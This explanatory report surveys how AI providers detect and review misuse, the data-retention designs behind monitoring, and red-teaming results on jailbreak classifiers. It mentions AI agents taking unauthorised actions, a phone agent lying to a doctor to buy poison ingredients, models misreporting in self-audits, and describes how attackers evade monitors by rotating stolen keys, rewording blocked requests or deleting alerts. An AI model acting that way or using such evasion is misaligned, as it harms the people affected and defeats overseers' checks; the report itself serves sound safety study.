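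Self-assessment has found misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. In one investigation, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate scams in which the fraudster first wins the victim's trust. 凤凰网 also mentions cases where Claude, working as an agent, took actions the user had not authorised.

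With a false-positive rate of 1%, a million harmless conversations a day would produce 10,000 false flags, too many for people to review. So Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every day and passes on the accounts with several high-priority flags. An honest user with 100 conversations should get about one false flag, and the chance of five or more is about 1 in 300 if the flags are independent. Someone who misused the model in all 100 would get around 78 flags. A large company with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 100 false flags, so the count means little unless the provider compares it with the account's total traffic.

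### Asking a fooled model to judge itself

Self-assessment can fail because a jailbreak that got Claude to answer may also get it to label the conversation harmless. O'Shei (2026) calls this a "circular dependency" in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*. He argues that small moderation models often misjudge context, but that the jailbreak has not already worked on them.

Models often answer requests that they can recognise as harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the harmful queries it had correctly identified, and Mistral Large more than half. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) describes a similar gap in agents that operate phones, where the model's awareness of the danger was present but suppressed while it carried out the task. In such cases, asking the model a separate question about safety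 may well get the right answer, because it no longer has a task to complete.

A lie about the facts is a different problem. If a burglar claims to be a locksmith locked out of his own workshop, and the model accepts the claim when it answers, it will probably still accept it a moment later because the lie is still in the conversation. A separate classifier might also be misled, since it has only the same text. Information from outside the conversation would help either of them. According to 凤凰网, an administrator overseeing security testing can add a list of approved targets to the assessment instruction, and Claude then passes work on those targets and flags attacks on others.

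The published results only partly answer the objection. The 78% covers every conversation that the stronger classifier marked, which may include many where Claude refused and so had not been fooled. A separate figure for the conversations where Claude complied would be a better test. In an experiment that comes closer to this, Anthropic tried self-assessment as a live block, and attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this to feedback, since an attacker who sees a block can keep rewording the request until it gets through. That explanation is plausible, and it favours using self-assessment offline, where attackers don't immediately learn that they were flagged. Still, attackers who could adapt got past both Claude and its self-assessment more than half the time.

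Research on another task gives more reason for caution. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) asked 12 models to audit their own tendency to infer too much about users, and compared their results with an outside judge's. Models that reported lower rates tended to get higher rates from the judge. Qwen3-8B reported the lowest rate, 13.0%, while the judge gave it the highest, 48.7%. With only 12 models the correlation is very uncertain, and the likely cause is that some models label themselves more strictly than others. Anthropic's training should reduce that problem because it teaches Claude to match one stronger model's standard, but it also teaches Claude to miss what the stronger model misses.

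Self-assessment is least dependable when the model itself is the danger, because a model that deceives the user in its answer could also lie in its assessment. The unauthorised actions Claude has been caught taking so far suggest that current models often report such actions honestly, but nobody can count the cases they did not report.

These weaknesses call for a second check that does not depend on the main model's judgement. O'Shei recommends keeping fixed controls that the model's reasoning cannot override. Among the three defences tested on phone agents, a separate detector offered the best balance of cost, applicability and performance. Zhang and colleagues likewise use self-assessment in addition to Anthropic's other classifiers.

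### Human review and enforcement

Automated flags go into a queue, with the most serious first. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older page, describes people deciding borderline cases and auditing the automated systems. For computer use, Sumers and colleagues had reviewers begin with the report on an account. If it seemed to indicate a violation, the reviewer read the interactions it cited and a random sample of the account's other interactions. The random sample matters because a few bad interactions could give a misleading picture of an otherwise harmless account. The team then used the reviewers' decisions to measure the system's mistakes and improve its instructions.

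Automation can narrow the work of finding misuse, as it did in a 2026 review by Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging for the contractors' chats. Flagged conversations never reached reviewers, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that people had sent, looking for harmful biology.

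| Stage | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Left to explain | 62 |

Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading flagged transcripts reveals false alarms, but to learn much about what Sonnet 5 missed, someone would have to read a sample of the unflagged ones.

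Besides warning a user or closing the account, Anthropic may slow down, limit or suspend access under its usage policy.

A provider can also report a user to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases. On a Friday in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified the police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man later said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. Six weeks after the first case, a woman in Florida wrote that she would attack a sheriff's office. Automated monitoring flagged her messages, reviewers read them, and Anthropic reported her. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge.

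Brinsa objects that outsiders cannot find out who decides to report a threat, how quickly, or how serious the threat must be. He does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet. Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company pass information to the police if it honestly and reasonably thinks this is needed to protect someone from serious harm, which leaves much to the reviewer's judgment. In the first case, nearly four days passed between the threat and the report, and Anthropic's spokesperson said the process had worked as intended.

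Confirmed cases also feed back into the live safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, some found by automated safeguards and others by its investigators. Anthropic used the results to update Claude's classifiers and to extend its probes to behaviour typical of the most dangerous users. Such training data includes only people whom Anthropic caught, so random sampling and outside tips are worth keeping even when the automated systems seem to work well.

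### Operations that providers have caught

Anthropic disclosed the best-known case in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company said it had detected the operation in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code to attempt intrusions into roughly thirty organisations, and the model carried out most of the work on its own.

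By the following year this way of working had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the threat report from September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include cyberattacks, scams, influence campaigns, surveillance, and attempts to misuse the model for biology and conventional weapons. One Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A Chinese-speaking group targeted about fifty. Anthropic gives durations for several other operations:

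| Operation | Duration |
|---|---|
| A hacktivist's campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks | A month, entirely on stolen API keys |
| Data thieves' attacks on other organisations with one victim's API key | About three weeks |
| A criminal group's attacks on roughly thirty AI companies | About four days |
| Theft of login tokens from more than 40 companies' systems | About 34 hours |
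| From one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems | About three hours |

These are the lengths of the attacks, which may differ from the time Anthropic took to notice them. A daily review has many chances to cut short a month-long campaign, but a three-hour break-in will often be over before the review runs. Stopping fast attacks depends on the live classifiers, or on flags that someone acts on within minutes.

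Stolen keys also make grouping by account less effective. The hacktivist's software rotated between keys, so the attacks blended in with the traffic of the keys' owners. In an invented example, an attacker spreads 500 exchanges a day over 50 stolen keys, and each owner sends 5,000 harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, each account already has about 50 false flags a day, and the attacker adds at most ten, so no single account stands out. The provider has to notice that the same tools or targets keep appearing in accounts that should have nothing in common.

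None of the misuse in the September report involved Claude Fable or Mythos-class models, except for one case of illicit distillation. Anthropic says these models' safeguards greatly reduce what the models can do in a cyberattack. That may partly explain the result, but Fable 5 came out only in June, so attackers had much less time to use it. The report also cannot include operations that Anthropic never found.

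OpenAI publishes similar case studies. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers romance scams, other fraud and several covert influence operations, one of them linked to China. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the announcement of the report, notes that such activity seldom stays on one platform and that the Chinese influence operator had used more than one AI model. If an operator plans a campaign with one company's model and translates a post with another's, the translation request may look ordinary, and neither company can connect the two uses from its own traffic. Anthropic shares intelligence from its cases with authorities and other companies where it considers that appropriate.

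## Deciding what is stored, where, and who may read it

To connect exchanges across days or accounts, a monitoring system needs some record of the earlier ones. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security researcher might ask either question, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

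Many banks, hospitals and law firms are reluctant to let a vendor keep records of their exchanges with a model, because their prompts may contain details of an unannounced merger, medical notes or advice to a client. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material and drug-safety reports. They also said that they must notify their own customers and update contracts each time a new vendor holds their data.

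The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, lets vendors hold personal data under certain conditions, so Willing's claim that this kind of storage violates it is too strong. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* more cautiously calls storage by the provider awkward to approve under the GDPR. US health privacy law can also permit storage, and Anthropic offers healthcare customers an arrangement that relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of immediate deletion. Many firms are therefore probably held back by their contracts, internal rules and approval process rather than by an outright legal ban.

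### What zero data retention promises

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider processes a request, returns the answer and stores neither. ZDR is available to approved business customers but not on consumer plans. The live classifiers still check each exchange, since they need the text only while the model is working.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists exceptions to the promise. The company may keep content when the law requires it, may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years, and keeps its classifiers' results. If the safety systems flagged 0.05% of exchanges, a law firm with 100,000 exchanges a month could have 50 of them stored each month, most of them probably harmless.

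OpenAI makes a stricter promise about flagged content. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that OpenAI staff cannot review prompts or answers from zero-data-retention customers, and gives one exception, for suspected child sexual abuse images. US law requires providers to report apparent cases, so OpenAI keeps the flagged images for manual review.

Customers can also use features that ZDR doesn't cover without noticing, because some features work only if the provider stores data. Anthropic keeps uploaded files until someone deletes them or they expire, batch jobs for 29 days, and data from the code-execution tool for up to 30 days. The API generally doesn't block these features for ZDR customers, so a developer who uploads a client's contract as a file creates a stored copy that the agreement doesn't cover. Anthropic also enables ZDR separately for each organisation,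 so a company that adds a new one has to request ZDR for it.

### How the terms changed during 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that all prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 be stored for 30 days. It calls these models and their successors Covered Models. The rule mainly affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), because 30 days was already Anthropic's standard setting. (Elsewhere, though, its documentation describes conversation content as not retained by default except with Covered Models.) ZDR remained available for other models. An organisation could also turn on storage in a single workspace, a separately managed part of its account, and use Fable 5 only there.

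Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two kinds of attack as reasons for storing text. In one, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. The other is a long campaign of espionage or extortion whose pattern shows only over many requests. The second is the better argument. Anthropic already keeps classifier results under zero data retention (ZDR), so it could notice a burst of flagged variations from one account without having the prompts. Those results are much less useful for detecting a campaign in which every request looks ordinary.

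By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations stored under the rule. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and get logs of who accessed their data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the June version of the policy, links to a technical white paper on the threats to the stored data and the controls against them.

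The change was more abrupt for customers of Amazon Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform that offers models from many companies. Bedrock stored nothing by default. To use Fable 5, customers had to turn on a mode that AWS said allowed Bedrock to "retain and share your inference data with model providers". InfoQ (2026) pointed out that some teams had chosen Bedrock because their data did not leave it.

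On 12 June, three days after launch, AWS announced that it was withdrawing the models at Anthropic's request because of the US export controls. The setting stayed on, and InfoQ advised teams that had enabled it to restore zero retention. The security research firm Securosis complained that the setting did not appear in AWS's web console and that it was unclear whether changes to it were logged, so an auditor might never find it. AWS had a control that blocked every mode except zero retention, but had described it only in a subsection of the documentation.

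In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one. But it called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests.

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in requiring data retention. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns across exchanges while keeping zero data retention (ZDR). According to The Next Web, *The Wall Street Journal* described this as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers. The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let enterprises hold the required data in their own cloud accounts, according to Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026).

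Anthropic announced that plan on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). It had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with plain ZDR. Anthropic limits this option to internal business applications, so the maker of a cooking app could not use it for the app itself. On Bedrock, the option runs until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

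For those months, Anthropic has been running its most capable models for some customers without the monitoring across requests that it had called essential. It chose which customers were eligible, which should keep out most deliberate abusers. But this selection does much less to stop thieves from using an eligible customer's credentials, a problem that Anthropic had given as a reason for storing data.

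A public beta of EFS followed in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, lists the supported platforms as the Claude Platform, its AWS version, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to come.

OpenAI had promised to start rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical white paper in September. As of early December, it does not appear to have published the paper or announced a wider release, so the August preview and press briefings remain the main public account of how the system works. Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web.

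### OpenAI's design

Suppose a thief has stolen a bank employee's API key and, over a week, asks the questions in Houze's example. With Private Safety Processing, the bank's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure the bank controls. OpenAI is also developing an option in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys the bank controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

An automated system examines the related exchanges together. If it finds a pattern, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity but none of the text, and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. The bank receives the full alert and can investigate using its own records. It can choose to send OpenAI some of the content to appeal or to help with an investigation.

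The encryption limits what people can read, but the monitoring software presumably still has to read the text, because a language model cannot in practice search encrypted text for signs of an attack. Something has to decrypt the exchanges first, at least briefly, so the privacy of the design depends on where that happens and on what the software can send out. OpenAI has not yet explained either in detail.

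### Anthropic's design

With EFS, the bank's prompts and outputs go to storage, such as Amazon S3, in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Once the transfer is complete, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy. Anthropic's automated systems then read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for signs of cyber or biological misuse, stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.

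Anthropic has not disclosed how long the window is, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The length matters because, if the thief waits ten days between questions, a seven-day window never contains two of them, while a 30-day window contains at least three.

When the system finds something, it creates a report called a Safety Case. The bank can collect the report from its storage or through an API and feed it into its other security software. A Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so the bank's investigators have to look up the conversations in their own logs. No one at Anthropic or the cloud company can read those conversations.

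Pogorelec adds that the data cannot be used to train classifiers. This weakens safety, because Anthropic has used confirmed cases of misuse to improve its live classifiers, and here it can learn from a case only if the customer shares it.

Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company can, for example, hold its own data and still let Anthropic's reviewers examine flagged exchanges. Under the fullest version, Anthropic's batch service does not accept new jobs and Anthropic-hosted agents do not run. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

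The table compares these designs with the older arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the content is stored | What offline monitoring can cover | Who receives a flag | Whose staff may read the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard retention, required for Covered Models | Anthropic's systems, for 30 days | Many exchanges and accounts | Anthropic | Anthropic's reviewers, after a flag |
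| Plain ZDR | Nowhere, with the exceptions above | No stored text to search | The provider, from live checks | Nobody's, with the exceptions above |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's under the customer's keys | Related exchanges | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer's; OpenAI's only for what the customer shares |
| EFS with ZDR | The customer's cloud account, under its own keys | A rolling window of exchanges | The customer | The customer's |
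| Covered Models on Bedrock, without EFS or interim ZDR | AWS, for up to 30 days | Stored exchanges | AWS | AWS's, not Anthropic's |
| Covered Models on Google-managed Google Cloud, without EFS or interim ZDR | Google's environment, for 30 days | Depends on Google's terms | Depends on Google's terms | Depends on Google's terms |

### Similar names, different data holders

Which company handles a customer's data depends on how the customer buys Claude, and the product names make this easy to get wrong. Amazon offers both "Claude Platform on AWS", where Anthropic handles the data under the same terms as its own API, and "Amazon Bedrock", where AWS handles it. Google Cloud also sells both an Anthropic-managed and a Google-managed version. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic handles the data.

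AWS now says that it stores and processes the retained exchanges for Covered Models on Bedrock itself and does not share them with the model provider. This differs from its June announcement. AWS also documents a review mode in which its own staff, but not the model provider's, can read retained content. Some providers require this review for access to their models. A customer who wants no human review therefore has to check the cloud company's terms as well as Anthropic's.

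Under EFS, the cloud company still operates the safeguards on Bedrock and on the Google-managed version, and the data never leave its environment. Fewer companies handle the text as a result, but Anthropic learns less about misuse of its own models. A customer banned by one company might also be able to keep using the models through another unless the companies share what they find.

### When the customer is the source of the misuse

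Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), described the August disagreement as one about evidence. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. By that description, EFS goes further than OpenAI's design, because the customer holds both the case and the alert.

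This works well for an ordinary stolen key. The bank knows what its employees normally do, can cancel the key within minutes, and has a strong incentive to do so. Anthropic might need days to work out from the traffic alone that the requests were not coming from the bank.

This arrangement works less well if the thief gains full control of the bank's cloud systems, like the intruder who took over a company's cloud in about three hours. The thief might then read the alerts, delete them, or cut off the monitoring system's access to the stored exchanges. Records held by Anthropic would have been out of reach. A bank can reduce this risk by keeping the logs and keys in a separate account with different administrators. Anthropic could also refuse requests whenever its monitoring loses access to the storage, much as its API already refuses Fable 5 requests from organisations that haven't turned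 on retention.

The design has a larger gap when the customer is the wrongdoer. A front company would receive the alerts about its own activity and could ignore them, or use them to learn what the monitoring detects.

Anthropic has some protection against this because it offers EFS only to eligible organisations and its live classifiers still block individual requests. Its ZDR terms also let it keep classifier results, so it could close an account that has had many requests blocked. But it introduced stored monitoring to catch misuse that live checks miss, and the announcement describes flags for that misuse going only to the customer. A Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so Anthropic could receive copies of the most serious Safety Cases without reading anyone's text. Neither the September announcement nor Pogorelec's account of the beta mentions Anthropic receiving copies.

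The terms don't fully rule out Anthropic looking at content. Its two-year exception for flagged content appears under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement", which seems to include EFS. That would be hard to reconcile with the promise that Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer. A banking group that helped with the design said it had worked out with Anthropic the conditions under which a person may look at content. The September announcement doesn't list those conditions, which may matter more to a cautious customer than anything it does include.

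OpenAI's design works better against a dishonest customer, because OpenAI receives a signal and can suspend the account without the customer's help. But it has to decide whether to suspend without seeing the evidence. Abusive accounts are rare, so most flagged accounts may be innocent, just as most blocked exchanges can be. The category and severity in the signal may not show which accounts are abusive.

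OpenAI could ask every flagged customer for an explanation. Abusers would refuse or send something innocent, but some law firms would also refuse because they cannot hand over privileged material, so a refusal is weak evidence of abuse. A customer that bought zero data retention (ZDR) to keep its content private may have to give up some of that privacy to clear its name. OpenAI hasn't said how severe a signal must be before it suspends an account, or whether the customer can respond first.

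Both designs also make it harder to connect misuse across customers. If an attacker spreads a campaign over 50 stolen keys from 50 companies, the evidence is split across 50 separate stores. OpenAI would receive at most 50 signals of the same category, and could not tell from the category alone that the requests named the same target. Both companies say they want to catch patterns across accounts. To do that across customers that hold their own data, the monitoring systems would have to send out something more specific than a category, such as a coded fingerprint of the target's name, which would slightly weaken the privacy promise.

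### Privacy objections, and what outsiders can check

Popular AI objects that moving a mandatory copy to the customer's cloud does not eliminate it. In a statement that Willing quotes, Anthropic claims that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". This fairly describes what Anthropic can read, but is less accurate about what data is stored. Anthropic's EFS documentation defines "not stored" as not stored by Anthropic. A law firm that has promised a client to keep no record of certain work could use plain ZDR without breaking its promise, but not EFS.

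The objection probably applies to OpenAI too. Gogia pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, and OpenAI's description implies that related exchanges remain stored somewhere. OpenAI has not made clear whether a customer that now deletes everything would have to start keeping logs.

People other than the provider may also seek access to stored logs. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a September article from DeepLearning.AI, treats courts' access to customer-held logs as an open question. A company being sued might have to hand over 30 days of its employees' prompts, which would not exist under plain zero data retention (ZDR). The article also criticises the vague definition of unsafe use, which makes it hard for customers to predict what the monitoring will flag.

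Customers can check some of the promises. With EFS, a bank can confirm that the files are in its own account and, if it has set up logging, see when the monitoring system read them or used its encryption key. It can also withdraw the key. It cannot check the claims that no copy remains, that no employee can look, and that only a limited signal leaves the system, because these concern what happens on the provider's machines after the monitoring system decrypts the text. As of September, according to DeepLearning.AI, neither design had been independently audited. Customers must also mostly trust the provider to follow the approved-reviewer rules for standard retention, although eligible customers can get access logs.

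Confidential computing and remote attestation can make such claims checkable. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses both in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing runs software in a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. With remote attestation, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. The customer's system compares this fingerprint with that of a version experts have inspected, and releases the encryption key only if the two match.

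A customer would then need to trust the chip's maker and the inspectors, but rely much less on the provider's word. However, even a harmless update changes the fingerprint, so someone has to inspect every new version before customers accept it. This could delay a safety team, which may want to update its monitoring within hours of discovering a new kind of attack. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. OpenAI has not said publicly which of these techniques Private Safety Processing uses.

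Attestation would show which software ran, but not how well it detects misuse. Neither company has published a catch rate or a false-positive rate for monitoring customer-held data. A customer could estimate the false positives by investigating its own alerts. It would have to stage misuse, with the provider's permission, and count how many alerts arrived to estimate the misses.

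## Red-teaming the safeguards and reading the results

Providers also find out what their live classifiers miss by red-teaming, which means paying people to attack the system and counting how often the attackers succeed. They can't measure that rate from ordinary traffic because nobody knows how many harmful requests it contains.

### How a test works

Cunningham and colleagues gave participants API access to a guarded model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants had to find one method that would get detailed answers to all eight. Because everyone gets the same questions, Anthropic can compare results across people and, more loosely, across classifiers.

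Pay rises with the number of questions answered, and the top prize has ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across campaigns. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a similar bounty and calculates that its top reward of $26,000 equals $520 an hour if a skilled attacker needs 50 hours. Most participants earn far less because they never find anything that qualifies.

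To grade an answer that an attacker has obtained, Anthropic first collects answers to the same question from a model without safeguards. Other models turn those answers into a rubric, a list of the details a useful answer contains, and check the attacker's answer against it. For a harmless question, such as how to brew a particular beer, the rubric might list the yeast, the temperatures and the timings. If the model without safeguards usually scores eight points, the attacker's answer needs four to pass.

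Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions, with each answer earning at least half the unguarded model's score. An attack that gets five complete answers therefore doesn't count, even though one that gets six answers at exactly half the score does. This threshold fits Anthropic's expectation that someone building a weapon needs help repeatedly, but it excludes attacks that would be enough for someone who needs only one or two answers.

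The half-score rule also affects the paper's headline result, which is that no attack on the final system drew answers to all eight questions that were "comparable in detail to an undefended model". An answer counted as comparable if it was at least half as detailed as the undefended model's.

Automated graders make mistakes. In a public test in February 2025, the grading model refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result with a better setup. Most people resubmitted, and Anthropic regraded submissions from the two participants who had got stuck on the last question. Even a small error rate could have affected the test's outcome, because it depended on a handful of people.

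### The human tests of 2025

Anthropic's first bug bounty tested the prototype classifiers for two months. Anthropic invited 405 people, and the 183 who actively took part spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break the classifiers. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one, but the prototype was too strict for commercial use.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a classifier-guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants spent roughly 3,700 hours trying, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of their methods was universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

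In this test, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, so drawing out one answer was fairly common, although people often cite the test for its single universal jailbreak. Few managed to do so repeatedly. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, the four who got answers to all eight questions needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. After getting seven answers, they still needed at least three more hours to get the eighth.

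Two features made the challenge easier than a real attack. The automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and on the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Someone building a weapon could check an answer only by trying it out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could retrain them and investigate accounts that kept triggering them. The time limit made the challenge harder, because a real attacker could keep trying after seven days.

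### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues put all four of their designs through human red-teaming. Participants found 21 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 1.7 million queries.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 27 hours on average, for the four that answered all eight questions |
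| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 100 hours, for the one that answered all eight |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 33 hours on average, for all five |
| Probe, then probe and Haiku classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 30 hours, for the only one |

No attack in the bounty programme answered all eight questions on either of the last two systems. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two external classifiers, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The table leaves out these jailbreaks, which fully broke that system. Cunningham and colleagues don't mention whether the same experts attacked the final system.

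The discovery times are hard to compare because they cover different sets of attacks. The paper also highlights that the final system had the longest minimum discovery time, but that measure favours a system in which few attacks were found. The fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if both systems are equally hard to beat.

### How much the counts prove

The final system's rate of finds is a little over a quarter of the oldest system's, but chance alone could produce a gap of that size. Suppose the final system were exactly as easy to beat as the oldest one. At the oldest system's rate of 0.0187 per thousand queries, 198,000 queries would yield

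λ = 198 × 0.0187 ≈ 3.7

vulnerabilities on average. If finds occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* finds is

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) · λ^*k* / *k*!

The chance of one find or none is therefore

P(0) + P(1) = e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

A system no better than the old one would do this well, with one find or none, about 12% of the time. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the old rate is an estimate based on only 13 finds. If both systems were equally easy to beat, each of the 14 finds would have a 22% chance of coming from the final system's test, and one or none would come from it about 15% of the time. Lowering the 12% figure to the customary 5% would have taken a test of about 254,000 queries with a single find.

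The counts are even weaker evidence on whether the final system is stronger than the cascade before it. If the final system had the same rate as the cascade, its test would yield 1.7 finds on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. The data are compatible with a true rate for the final system anywhere from about 0.1 to 28 finds per million queries.

The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems as a group, which had eight finds in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the oldest system, we would expect them to have about 12 of the 21 finds, and the chance of eight or fewer would be less than 5%. Judging the request and answer together therefore probably helped. Anthropic also has separate evidence for adding the probe from tests on recorded attacks, although the attackers had no chance to adapt to it.

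All these calculations somewhat overstate the precision of the results, because they treat the finds as independent when they are not. One talented participant may discover several related weaknesses, and a thousand queries from one person's script are not a thousand separate ideas. If a few people account for most of the 13 finds, a different group of participants could easily have found five or 25.

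### What else changed between the tests

The tests also differed in ways the calculation doesn't account for. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions and rubrics to practise on. Sharma and colleagues had found that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, so replacing questions can change the count on its own. The practice material probably helped attackers, which would make the later results more impressive.

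Anthropic also changed the rewards, raising the top prize to $35,000, adding a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of the unguarded model's detail, and paying more for universal attacks and less for partial ones. A method that answered six questions already qualified as a high-risk vulnerability, but someone who had one now had more reason to keep working on it and less reason to submit it as it was. Both effects could lower the number of high-risk vulnerabilities reported.

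The guarded models also differed. The oldest system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two Claude Opus 4, and the last Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this difference matters little for the first two systems because the whole system's robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. That is reasonable, though a model that refuses more on its own will still stop some attacks before the classifier has to.

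The number of queries depends partly on the classifier being tested. Anthropic counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. A stricter classifier refuses more queries, so more participants are counted and the apparent rate of finds per query falls.

### Why hours and queries measure effort

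Anthropic estimates from API logs, divided into five-minute blocks, that participants spent 1,736 hours attacking the final system. This method would miss time spent thinking or reading. Participants sent about 114 queries per estimated hour, so many must have come from scripts. The discovery times are self-reported. One top prize of $35,000 spread over all those hours would come to about $20 an hour, which is not much for an expert who could do other security work.

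The many hours of red-teaming show that these testers mostly failed with the pay and tools they had. The system's safety also depends on how many people attack it in real life, how skilled they are, and what one success is worth to them. Suppose real attackers make a million comparable attempts a year. At the final system's measured rate, they would find about five high-risk vulnerabilities. Five might be tolerable if hobbyists find and report them, but even one could be too many if a group planning an attack finds it and keeps it secret.

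Human effort is also becoming a poor guide to what attackers can do. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran bounties on eight questions against three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. It then built an automated red-teaming system and ran it on the same questions. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the automated system beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and tied on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

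This helps a provider that can run such a system before each release, but it also weakens older claims. An attacker with a capable model may be able to break, within two days, a classifier that withstood 1,700 hours of attempts by people. The experts who broke the two-stage cascade had already used automated tools. Anthropic has promised a fuller account of its system. How much inside access the system had will be important, because an outside attacker can't see a classifier's scores.

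### From test results to a claim of sufficient safety

A provider still has to decide whether the results are good enough for release. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report for the launch of Claude Opus 4 sets out the reasoning in unusual detail.

Anthropic's policy required safeguards that were robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic could not quantify this requirement because nobody has solid statistics on how often AI leads to the weapons the policy covers. It therefore interpreted the requirement as a duty to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. A stricter reading would demand protection against every path, or complete protection against the likely ones, but Anthropic rejected it as disproportionate.

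The rest of the argument goes roughly as follows:

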